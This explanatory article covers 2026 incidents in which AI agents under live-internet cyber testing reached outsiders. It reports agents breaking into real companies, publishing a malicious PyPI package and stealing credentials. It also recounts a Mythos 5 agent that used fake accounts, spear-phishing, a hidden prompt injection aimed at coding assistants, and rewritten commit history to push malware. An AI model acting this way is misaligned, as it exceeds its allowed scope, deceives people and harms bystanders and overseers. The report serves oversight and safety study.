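# Third-party harms from live internet testing of AI agents

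## Live testing of AI agents and the outsiders it can reach

An AI agent is a language model that carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Live internet testing means running an agent in an evaluation or experiment where its actions can reach real websites, services and people. AI developers, government institutes and contractors do this mainly to learn what a new model can do, especially whether it could carry out a cyberattack. In 2026 several of these tests affected third parties, people who neither ran the tests nor agreed to take part in them. Agents told to break into fictional companies broke into real ones. One agent published a malicious software package, and another invented identities to pressure a programmer into accepting harmful code.

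### What an agent evaluation consists of

A test of an agent needs a task, a set of tools and a record of what the agent did with them, whereas a chatbot can be tested on its answers alone. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up, from a trial that government testing bodies of eight countries and the European Commission ran together. The agent received a task and a choice of tools. Human annotators and two other language models then read the whole trajectory (the prompt, every tool call with the reasoning before it, and the final output) and marked it pass or fail. In the part of the trial on fraud and leaked information, the tools were synthetic, meaning that their code imitated an action, such as sending money, without performing it. This sacrificed some realism but lowered the risk that an agent's mistake would affect anyone.

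Tests of hacking ability come in two main forms, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag task as a fictional scenario in which the model is told that a piece of secret data, the flag, is on another machine and must break in and retrieve it by whatever method it finds. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network that mimics real systems, in which an agent may work for hundreds of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, uses both. Digital Today reported that when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the model solved 71.4 percent of the hardest capture-the-flag tasks on average, including one in under 11 minutes that might take a human expert 12 hours. AISI then tested the model in a range with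 32 stages.

The two forms can also overlap, as when a flag is hidden at the far end of a range. Testing is moving toward ranges, which are larger and more lifelike. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, by Irregular, a security firm that builds tests for AI developers, describes a shift from multiple-choice questions to challenges in the style of hacking competitions, "harder but often unrealistic", and then to scenarios that mirror real operations. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from AISI also presents ranges as a way to address the limits of capture-the-flag tests. Testers have more reason to use a real internet connection when a scenario closely follows a real attack.

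Every test has a scope, meaning the systems and people the agent may act on and the methods it may use. An action is unsanctioned if it falls outside that scope and the testers neither asked for nor approved it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, uses a similar concept ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This definition covers breaches of the operator's rules, whether or not they harm an outsider. An agent can exceed its scope without harming anyone, and it can also break into a stranger's database while following its prompt exactly.

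*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies the tools of criminology to the 2026 incidents and draws this distinction more explicitly. For each departure, Lemieux and Abouzeid ask whose rule the agent broke: the user's, the developer's, or that of a third party whose systems it touched. A developer may accept an action that the affected party does not. They also take words such as "believed", when applied to a model, to describe only what its written reasoning contained, which is a sensible way to read the testers' own accounts.

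### Why testers remove filters and open the network

Developers usually release their strongest models with cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Testers often switch these off because, if a model fails to break into a network while its filter is on, nobody can tell whether the model lacked the ability or the filter stopped it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute, as a trusted partner of the developers, may disable the filters to find a model's underlying capability. OpenAI (2026), in a statement of 4 August, gives the same reason for lowered safeguards in outside tests. Anthropic also ran its evaluations without the usual filters, though the models kept their safety training.

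The simplest reason to give agents internet access during tests is that they need to download tools. AISI granted access for that reason, and because a capable human attacker would also have it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that threat scenarios are less realistic without controlled access, because real attackers rely on the internet. If a test understates what a model can do, a dangerous model might be released.

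These reasons are reasonable, but they do not justify open internet access for every test. An agent that needs to download tools does not need to be able to open accounts and write to strangers. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations have no internet access, and AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

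Both choices also move risk onto outsiders. Testers remove a filter that would have protected outsiders. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. The sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside them, protected the testers more than outsiders. AISI's virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to get through. Anthropic's evaluations ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. In both cases the agents could still reach the public internet, by choice in one and by mistake in the other.

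### How a test reaches outsiders

AISI's case is the clearest example of testers deliberately giving agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. It did not include rules for using the internet. AISI intended the edge of the range to be the boundary, but no technical barrier enforced it.

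Agents can overstep even on tasks that don't involve hacking. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that, as early as March, agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data providers for vulnerabilities when normal retrieval failed. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, reports a milder case from OpenAI's training or evaluation work, in which an agent put files online to get a browser citation it needed, without checking with the user first.

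Internet access left open by mistake differs from deliberate access because it also misleads the agent. Anthropic told the agent in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The agent could therefore mistake any real system it came across for part of the exercise. A realistic appearance was little evidence that a system was real, since good simulated ranges look realistic too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) compares this misconfiguration with AISI's case, in which access was deliberate.

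This mistake can lead to an attack on a particular victim if a test designer invents a target company whose name matches a real domain. The match is harmless while the network is sealed. Once the network is open, an agent that has trouble reaching the simulated target may look up the name and find the real domain. This happened in four of Anthropic's runs. Checking for matches at the design stage isn't enough, because people register new domains all the time, and Irregular now says that testers should check before each run.

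Sometimes an agent breaks out of a test environment that the tester had cut off from the internet. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed such a case involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's summary of that disclosure, the models left an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relays OpenAI's later finding that the models had affected more outside services than OpenAI first reported.

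Press coverage has tended to call all of these "escapes". Constantin (2026), in *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*, introduced the AISI case as an example of agents breaking out of safety tests. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* rightly objected that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, but then wrote that a Meta model "broke out" of a test at Irregular, where the connection had been left open by accident. The difference matters for prevention. A stronger sandbox would not have protected people whom AISI's agents could reach through their permitted internet access. Checking network settings carefully would have prevented the accidental connections, but it offers little protection against an agent that finds an unknown flaw in the isolation itself.

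Agents can also reach outsiders in experiments that are not security tests. An experimenter can give agents a browser and an email account, set them an open-ended goal and observe what they do on the public internet. Contact with outsiders is then the purpose of the experiment, or at least an expected part of it. The typical result is unwanted emails, code submissions and bug reports that somebody has to read.

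### One contractor, several developers

Most of the mistaken connections go back to a single firm, Irregular. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had cited Irregular's evaluations in its safety documentation for GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and that Anthropic and the UK government used the firm's framework for scoring the difficulty of cyber tests. A developer that hires such a firm gets independent scrutiny and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. But if one of the firm's tests contains an error, every client that buys that test is exposed to it.

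Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, and OpenAI did so on 4 August. Meta followed on 5 August, according to a letter from US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) demanding answers from the company. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems. Google was the last to disclose, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test by Irregular (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

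Irregular's own account centres on one scenario, meant to measure whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database. The model had to map the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Its instructions contained the fictional company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Irregular says that it normally checks whether such a name belongs to a real company or website, and that it missed this one because the domain was little known. In most runs the models stayed within the simulation. In a handful they targeted the real domain, often hundreds of turns into the simulation. In one instance a model went to another site with a similar name and collected credentials that someone had posted publicly. Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced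 simulations. Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 runs is compatible with that, though the two counts cover different sets of tests.

The firm also says it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been in place for the tests, and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. According to a source of Sabin's, another cause was that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how "typically internet-enabled" evaluations would run. That account is more consistent with the "misunderstanding" Anthropic described than with a simple mistake in a settings file.

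Parts of Irregular's account seem inconsistent with what its clients have published. The firm says that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and according to Cyber Daily, it told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. But Anthropic describes three incidents with three different fictional scenarios, only one of which involved the shared name. In September it added a fourth case, from January, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in evaluations from the same partner. Google also counted three companies, more than one domain and one similar-sounding site would account for. Most likely, all the cases involved the open connection and only some involved the unlucky name. If so, choosing names more carefully would fix only the smaller part of the problem.

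Irregular was slow to say how far the problem reached. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the firm would not tell him whether other clients were affected. Six weeks later, after Google's confirmation, Irregular said that all the relevant developers had known since late July, so it must have known about Google when it declined to answer. It says it timed its own account out of respect for its customers' disclosure processes, a reason that serves those customers.

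Irregular also promised a white paper on how to contain and run cyber evaluations securely. OpenAI mentioned the plan on 4 August and said it would take part. As of 3 November, the paper still had no publication date, and no public version had appeared by early December.

### Who the outsiders are

The most exposed individuals are maintainers, who review and accept changes to an open-source project, often as volunteers. Anyone can send them a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code), which someone then has to read. In AISI's case, an agent researched a project's maintainers and set up sockpuppets, false online identities that make it look as if independent people agree, to get its own pull request approved. Constantin writes that the agent based these accounts on real people. People whose identities an agent borrows are therefore also exposed, though they are easy to overlook.

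Bystanders sometimes intervene. A member of the public was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it in a secure environment built for the purpose. Anyone who does this is doing part of the tester's safety work, unpaid and with no way of knowing that there is a test.

Much of this takes place on code hosts and package registries. GitHub hosts software projects, and PyPI is the public registry from which programmers and automated systems install Python packages. GitHub confirmed that the agents' activity had broken its terms of service, and it worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify users. PyPI's own security systems removed the package that Claude had published. Agents also used smaller services, opening accounts with an email provider and with companies that route internet traffic.

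People who install software are exposed even without direct contact with the agent. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust and install, so the attacker doesn't need to know who they are. Claude's package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. One belonged to a security company that was not part of the test scenario. Its scanner installs new packages to check them for malware.

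An agent can also attack organisations by mistake. Some share a name with a fictional target, and others are simply within the agent's reach. An Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised one company's application. An organisation's customers and users can be affected too. When a model obtains several hundred rows from a production database, as happened in one of Anthropic's cases, the people those rows concern may also be third parties.

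### Attempted harm and harm that occurred

AISI reports that the most serious attempts failed and that its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. Its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, adds "to the best of our knowledge". This is credible for compromised systems, because the maintainer refused the code, but too generous about the effects on people. The maintainer spent time on a fraudulent proposal and on the invented people who vouched for it. According to Risky Bulletin, the agent emailed malware to two individuals. GitHub had to clean up. AISI itself acknowledges that some actions had a limited real-world effect, and that several attempts narrowly failed and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

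Other attempts failed for technical reasons. During the same AISI evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a server holding attack code to the public internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI found no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server.

In the Irregular tests, models did real harm. They took passwords and other credentials, read production data and used stolen access to get further in. Meta's model changed a website's database, so the owner has to find out what is still correct. Irregular's statement that it has no evidence of a breach of "a customer's systems" is consistent with this, because its customers are the AI developers and the companies that the models broke into had never hired it.

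Victims may not notice that they have been harmed. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure, Anthropic managed to reach two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A tester's report of no known harm therefore depends partly on how hard anyone has looked. Lost trust may be the hardest harm to detect. A maintainer who has dealt with invented reviewers has good reason to doubt the next newcomer, who may be genuine. None of the testers' accounts includes an estimate of this harm.

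### Incidents of 2026

| When | Model and test | Access | Event | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic model, Irregular test | By mistake | Claude reached real systems | Anthropic, September, per EconoTimes |
| From March | Agents on data-retrieval tasks | On purpose | Probing of public data providers for vulnerabilities | Independent laboratory, per Lemieux and Abouzeid |
| From April | Anthropic models, Irregular tests | By mistake | Break-ins at three organisations; malicious package on PyPI | Anthropic, 30 July |
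| May | Google model, Irregular test | By mistake | Gemini entered three companies' systems | Google, 18 September, per Sabin |
| Early July | Meta model, Irregular test | By mistake | Muse Spark 1.1 changed a website's database | Meta, 5 August, per Blunt Rochester |
| July | OpenAI models, OpenAI test | Isolation broken | Break-in at Hugging Face and other services | OpenAI, 21 July |
| By 29 July | OpenAI model, Irregular test | By mistake | Break-in at a real website | OpenAI, 4 August |
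| 25–28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI models, AISI test | On purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to plant code in an open-source project | AISI, 4 August |
| Before mid-September | OpenAI agent, training or evaluation | On purpose | Files uploaded to the internet without the user's consent | OpenAI, 16 September, per Chan |

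## The attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project

In most of the 2026 incidents agents attacked machines, but in the one at AISI, between 25 and 28 July, an agent also tried to manipulate people. It wrote to two programmers under false names, publicly denied that its code was malicious, and used a second account to back up what it said. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that AISI sees this deception as the largest difference from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

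### The evaluation

AISI wanted to compare the existing version of a cyber range called Doing Life with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts at the ranges between them. Each agent ran in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with standard hacking tools. It could run commands and write code for many hours without anyone stepping in. AISI left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

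AISI stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. That caveat may be weaker for Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model behind most of what followed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. The invited organisations may therefore be using something fairly close to what AISI tested.

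Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the prompt was the main boundary on the agents' behavior, and it contained no rule against social engineering (manipulating people to get access). There was no second model that could check the agents' actions as they happened and block them.

In some runs the prompt was also wrong. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that AISI gave agents on the second, harder range the prompt written for the first. Gooding adds that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, this error put the intended entry point out of scope. An agent that took the prompt literally had no permitted way in. The error doesn't explain every case, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the right instructions.

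Outside experts disagreed about whether this was a reasonable way to run a test. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents without classifiers then attacked real targets. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, though he thought AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. His defence supports the decision to test with internet access, but it is much less convincing for relying on a prompt to keep the agents away from third parties, because the exercise rewarded them for finding a way in.

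### The counts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5, which leaves one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
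| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, with a handful of related actions elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) also warns against using the 17-to-2 split to compare the two models, because AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions.

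### How two strangers became targets

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent could not find a route into the simulated target, so it searched GitHub for names from the range's fictional setting. One project's name contained a keyword from the exercise. Activity around that project led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the test machine's DNS cache, a list of domain names the machine had recently looked up. The agent concluded from these two coincidences that both developers and their software were part of the exercise, but neither developer had any connection with AISI.

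The agent chose myNetwork, a network scanning program that the second developer maintained. It expected that if the developer accepted malicious code and published a new release, a machine inside the range would automatically download and run the update, and the agent could then take control of that machine. No such machine existed. The Hacker News called the agent's reasoning "wrong at every link" but rated its execution much more highly.

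In Irregular's tests, the name of a fictional company in the prompt matched a real domain, a mistake that a tester could have caught by checking the name before the run. At AISI, by contrast, the agent itself searched GitHub for matches. Almost any keyword will match something on a site that large, so no check of names in advance would have protected these two developers.

AISI could not say to what extent the agent believed the people it was targeting were fictional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later re-creations of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that these people were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

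### The pull request and the public argument

Before it approached anyone, the agent researched both developers. It collected their email addresses, confirmed that one address was in use, and used past activity to estimate when its target would be online. It also set up several accounts under false names. It submitted a pull request to myNetwork from one of these accounts, miraholt31.

The pull request contained a working fix for a real bug and a dropper, a small program that fetches and runs further malicious code. The agent had tried to hide the dropper from automated checks. It commented that it had done "a quick self-review" and thought the change was ready to merge into the project.

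If the maintainer had agreed, the code would have compromised anyone working on the project and then, according to The Hacker News, anyone who later downloaded the installers. The agent wrote three versions of it. According to Chaos Labs, AISI judged that the earlier versions could have harmed developers and users, but that the last one relied on an address inside the range and would not have worked elsewhere. The danger was therefore greatest at the start, before anyone had objected.

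Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student with no role in the project, then posted a warning on its page that the pull request contained "a hidden malware dropper". The agent replied as miraholt31 that nothing in its code downloaded or executed anything. It replaced the malicious code with a new version and rewrote the history of its changes so that the version Demir had seen no longer appeared. It claimed the malicious code was accidentally left over from private testing. It kept asking the maintainer to accept the change throughout.

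Rewriting the history was a second deception, aimed at anyone who came to the page later. Programmers use a project's history to see who changed what and when. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, observes that investigators usually treat such records as traces of the conduct they are examining, and that here an agent was editing them during the dispute. This makes records held elsewhere much more important. Reuters later checked Demir's account against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, which the agent had not altered.

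The agent also used a second account, lbrandt-dev, to support its case. Posing as a myNetwork user, it wrote that it had reviewed the code and seen no malware, and the first account thanked it for its "independent verification". According to a summary of the model's reasoning, which Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, the agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". AISI adds that the agent considered returning under yet another identity once people had challenged the pull request.

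The second account was in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. AISI and Gooding describe the identities as fake or fabricated, which does not fit well with an early press report that the agent had based them on real people.

### Emails and hidden instructions

The pull request needed the maintainer's consent, which the agent also tried to bypass. It sent both developers spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages written for a particular recipient. SC Media reports that some carried malicious downloads meant to infect the developers' computers and capture their GitHub login details. With those details, the agent could have merged the pull request itself.

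As part of this campaign, the agent sent five transfers under invented sender names through a legitimate file-transfer service, which notified the developers by email. Two contained malicious code, and in the others the agent urged the maintainer to accept the pull request and publish a release. AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened any of them.

Other attacks targeted the developers' coding assistants, AI agents that read a project's discussions and then write or run code. On the page of myPhotos, another project by the same developer, the agent opened an issue (normally a report of a fault) containing a prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system follow its author's instructions. People looking at the page could not see this text, but coding assistants could read it. In it, the agent addressed three assistants by name (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) and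 told them to download and run a script. The agent also left a message for the next AI agent that came to the page, imitating an automated notice and falsely stating that the pull request had been approved.

These attacks are hard for a maintainer to guard against because reading the discussion carefully would not have revealed them. A developer could have rejected the pull request and then lost control of a computer by asking an assistant to look into a seemingly unrelated fault.

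Demir found this issue too, and set up a container, an isolated environment on a computer, to test the code safely. When the code ran, the agent briefly had full control inside the container. According to Chaos Labs, it looked around, tried to secure lasting access and watched for GitHub login details. It obtained nothing, and AISI found no evidence that it got out of the container. The container was the right precaution, because running the code directly on an ordinary laptop would have given the agent access to that laptop.

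### Demir and the maintainer

AISI's first report named neither Demir nor the project. Reuters identified both in an interview published on 20 August, which Carrier Management (2026) carried. Demir, who was 24 and studying at the University of Texas at Dallas, had applied for more than 20 internships over the summer without success. Some employers look at a programmer's activity on GitHub, so he was looking for projects that might need help when he came across the pull request.

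The two accounts that contradicted him argued in detail that he was wrong. He told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions, tested the code and stood by his warning. Claude helped him confirm the attack, though he didn't know at the time that another Claude model was behind it. He thought he was dealing with a human hacker "because it was clearly lying to me", and was shocked when AISI told him what the accounts were.

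Demir's doubt is the clearest evidence that the deception had an effect. The agent only had to make him unsure enough to withdraw the warning or stop replying, which would have left the maintainer with a working bug fix and two friendly voices in its favour. Demir also risked the reputation he was on GitHub to build, because he was publicly accusing another user of planting malware while an apparently independent engineer told everyone he was mistaken.

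Much less is known about the maintainer's experience. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, who appears in press accounts only under a GitHub username. According to the closing note, the pull request was closed "for security reasons", and SC Media reports that the maintainer confirmed the presence of a dropper. By then the maintainer had been targeted with a pull request whose contents kept changing, a public argument with two fake participants, a hidden trap on a second project, and fraudulent emails and file transfers. Rejecting the pull request also meant rejecting a working fix. Even less is on record about the other developer, who received emails because a project's name happened to contain a keyword from the exercise.

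Accounts differ on who stopped the attack. AISI wrote that a human maintainer caught the code and refused it, and mentioned separately that a member of the public had opened suspicious code in a secure environment. Reuters reported that Demir raised the alarm and the maintainer eventually agreed with him. The Reuters account is more detailed and draws on the archived discussion, so it is probably more reliable on the order of events. It also suggests that stopping the attack depended more on chance, since maintainers routinely review pull requests but nobody could have counted on a student looking for an internship to notice this one.

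Security experts whom Reuters consulted found the public argument especially disturbing. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the agent had moved from hacking into "interactive deception". Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher on software supply chains, said human attackers had already tried at least once to trick an open-source maintainer in a similar way, and he expected autonomous agents to make such attempts possible on a far larger scale. Reuters also cited NotPetya and SolarWinds, two supply-chain attacks that affected many organisations. It is unclear how many people use myNetwork, and therefore how many this attempt could have reached.

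### How one run's leftovers reached the next

AISI meant its 122 runs to be independent. Each agent started with no memory of earlier attempts and no connection to the others. But all of them could reach GitHub, and whatever one agent left there stayed after its run ended.

The largest collection of leftovers came from a different Mythos 5 run than the one that targeted myNetwork. Chaos Labs lists 145 repositories (folders that hold a software project), 33 releases, 4 public text snippets and 4 organisation accounts that the agent created on GitHub. Some of the repositories contained malicious instructions disguised as ordinary package information. Dependabot, a GitHub service that checks whether a project's components are up to date, processed them, and the code ran in at least 53 of its containers. GitHub builds those containers to handle untrusted code, and AISI found no sign that the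 agent had escaped them or compromised GitHub's own systems.

The agent had included an access token, which works like a password for a GitHub account, in one of the public snippets. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account, and used one of its repositories as a message board, where they left working instructions for later agents. AISI describes one agent that publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it was leaving behind. Later agents found and used them.

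In the one GPT-5.6 Sol run in AISI's count, the agent was among those that recovered a token left behind by a Mythos 5 agent. It used the account the token gave access to, signed up with outside companies that route internet traffic, and then put online an attack server that, according to OpenAI, never worked. So one developer's model used an account that another developer's model had created, without either developer knowing. This is another reason to be careful with the figures in the table, because Sol's two actions might not have happened, or might have looked different, without that token.

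AISI found that agents with the same task searched the same public places and came across useful things, and that some agents started leaving things there on purpose. This was enough to undo the separation between runs, because the virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems but not from a website they could all write to. Chaos Labs calls this a "swarm", although the same article criticises alarming accounts of AI swarms. The word suggests a group acting together under a common plan, which is more than AISI found.

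Reusing the account made the harm to outsiders last longer and spread further. An agent that inherited an account could act on the internet sooner because it did not have to create one. Other companies, such as the traffic-routing services, became involved through an account that should have gone out of use when the first run ended. Because the token was public, a criminal could have found it as easily as the agents did and taken over an account that already held malicious code, though there is no evidence that anyone did. When GitHub suspended the account, Mythos 5 posed as a human in an appeal, which also deceived the platform's reviewers.

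Scientific American reports similar behaviour among the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. For weeks, they had used a company system for storing software packages as a message board, and they set up a replacement after OpenAI deleted it. That board was on OpenAI's own infrastructure, whereas AISI's agents put theirs on a public platform, GitHub, which had to do part of the work of finding and removing it.

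### The finding of no real-world harm

AISI's August report stated that its investigations had "not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". In its follow-up of 23 October, AISI (2026) still called the incident serious but made the stronger claim that "no real-world harm was caused". It may have based this claim on the extra eleven weeks of work. However, in August AISI did not know whether anyone had opened the two file transfers that contained malicious code, and if that is still unknown, the evidence supports only the weaker wording.

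On the same day, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's actions had "impacted real people and organizations". The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, makes the stronger claim that the system "caused harm" by attempting to introduce the code. The entry deserves little weight because an AI system generated its summary, which wrongly describes the agent as the work of a British government lab, and because the OECD does not present the monitor's contents as its official view.

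AISI's finding is sound if harm means a lasting compromise of someone's system or data. The malicious code never became part of myNetwork, so no user received it. The agent obtained no login details from Demir's container, and the Dependabot containers worked as GitHub designed them to. Chaos Labs describes the finding in these narrower terms, as one about downstream harm, which is the best reading of it.

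It leaves out the time people lost, including the maintainer. Demir had to examine the code, test it and defend his warning against two opponents who did not exist. GitHub's staff had to deal with well over a hundred repositories and an appeal from a fictitious person. AISI has not published an estimate of the hours involved.

An account of harm that includes only compromised computers also leaves out the deception itself. According to Gooding, AISI's technical report calls this the first time the institute had seen "deception of this severity that was targeted at a real person" without prompting. Demir was misled about whom he was talking to and, for a while, about his own judgement. People ordinarily regard being lied to in this way as a wrong, even when they eventually see through the lie.

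The incident also exposed third parties to risk. The agent's code ran on machines that did not belong to AISI, first in a student's container and then in dozens of GitHub's containers. Both the student's and GitHub's containers had been built for suspicious code, which is why nothing worse happened, but AISI had no part in either precaution. While a pull request with working malware waited for one person's approval, the people who would have installed the next release of myNetwork were at risk, and most of them have probably never heard of the incident.

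The lack of lasting damage is therefore better evidence of the care taken by Demir, the maintainer and GitHub than of the safety of the test. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (Gooding, 2026) describes a later AISI evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also tried to plant malicious code using fake GitHub accounts and deceptive pull requests. The open-source projects it targeted were simulated, so no outsiders were involved.

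## The malicious package published on PyPI

The attack on myNetwork failed because a person had to approve the code and refused. Package registries have no such step, so Claude Mythos 5 needed nobody's approval to publish a malicious package on PyPI during one of Irregular's tests for Anthropic.

### How a registry spreads code

To install software from PyPI, a programmer types a command with the package's name or puts the name in a file that a build system reads later. The installer then downloads and sets up whatever PyPI holds under that name. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic Incident* that anyone with a free account can publish, and that a Python package can run its own code during installation and again when another program loads it. Installing a package therefore means running its author's code with whatever access the machine has. Other large registries, such as npm and RubyGems,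 work the same way.

Anyone can register an unclaimed package name on PyPI, which becomes a problem when instructions mention a package before it exists. Corgea (2026), a security firm, points out that companies do this in onboarding documents, setup scripts and instructions for AI agents. An outsider who registers the name first can supply the code that the company's staff and machines will install.

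Security companies automatically install new packages from the registry to see what they do, because a scanner of this kind has to run hostile code to detect it. Even a package with an obscure name and no users can therefore run on several companies' machines soon after it appears. A scanner that holds working credentials is at risk from every package it checks. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, inspects packages this way, and Sharma says it runs each one in a fresh environment that contains no useful passwords or keys, then destroys the environment.

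### From a setup document to a live database

Mythos 5's task was a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional company. By its 30th action, it had found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a route to the real internet, although the prompt had ruled out internet access. Anthropic published the fullest account of what followed on 9 September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which numbers the model's actions.

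During the exercise, the model found what looked like a made-up company's setup instructions for new developers. The instructions included installing a certain Python package from PyPI, and according to the document, one simulated user would do so periodically. The package did not exist. Between actions 60 and 69, the model decided to register the name, hide code in the package to collect the target's credentials, and wait for the simulated user to install it.

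Anthropic is unsure whether this was an intended solution to the exercise but finds it plausible. If it was, the scenario gave the model a reason to publish malware on a real registry, and the network settings were the only safeguard against it.

The model spent most of the session getting an account. It tried many ways to meet the sign-up requirements and succeeded only after more than a thousand actions. Anthropic said in July that a human participant would probably have realised from the effort involved that the package was going to the real PyPI.

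The model published its package somewhere between actions 1395 and 1450 and released three versions in all. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security vendors inspecting new packages. On one vendor's scanner, the hidden code found the vendor's access credentials and sent them to a collection point the model had set up. The model then used them to get into the vendor's live database.

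PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. (In its September report, Anthropic first gave the time as about 90 minutes, then corrected it the next day.) The run continued after the removal, and from action 1685 the model worked on another malicious package. Nobody intervened at any point, and the run ended only because the session timed out at action 1881.

In July, Anthropic thought the vendor's scanner had treated PyPI packages as safe to install. In September, it described all 15 installers as scanners that used sandboxed environments. The vendor's scanner could fit both descriptions, since a sandbox gives little protection if it contains working credentials. This weakness helps explain how the model got in, but it doesn't make the vendor a participant in the test.

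Accounts also differ on who caught the package. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, credits a security expert from Vienna who discovered the malware and warned others. Both could be right if the expert's warning set off the automatic removal.

### What the model wrote about the real internet

Early on, at action 81, Mythos 5 ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet." In its next block of reasoning, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real supply-chain attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded, with fair confidence, that the internet it could see was simulated.

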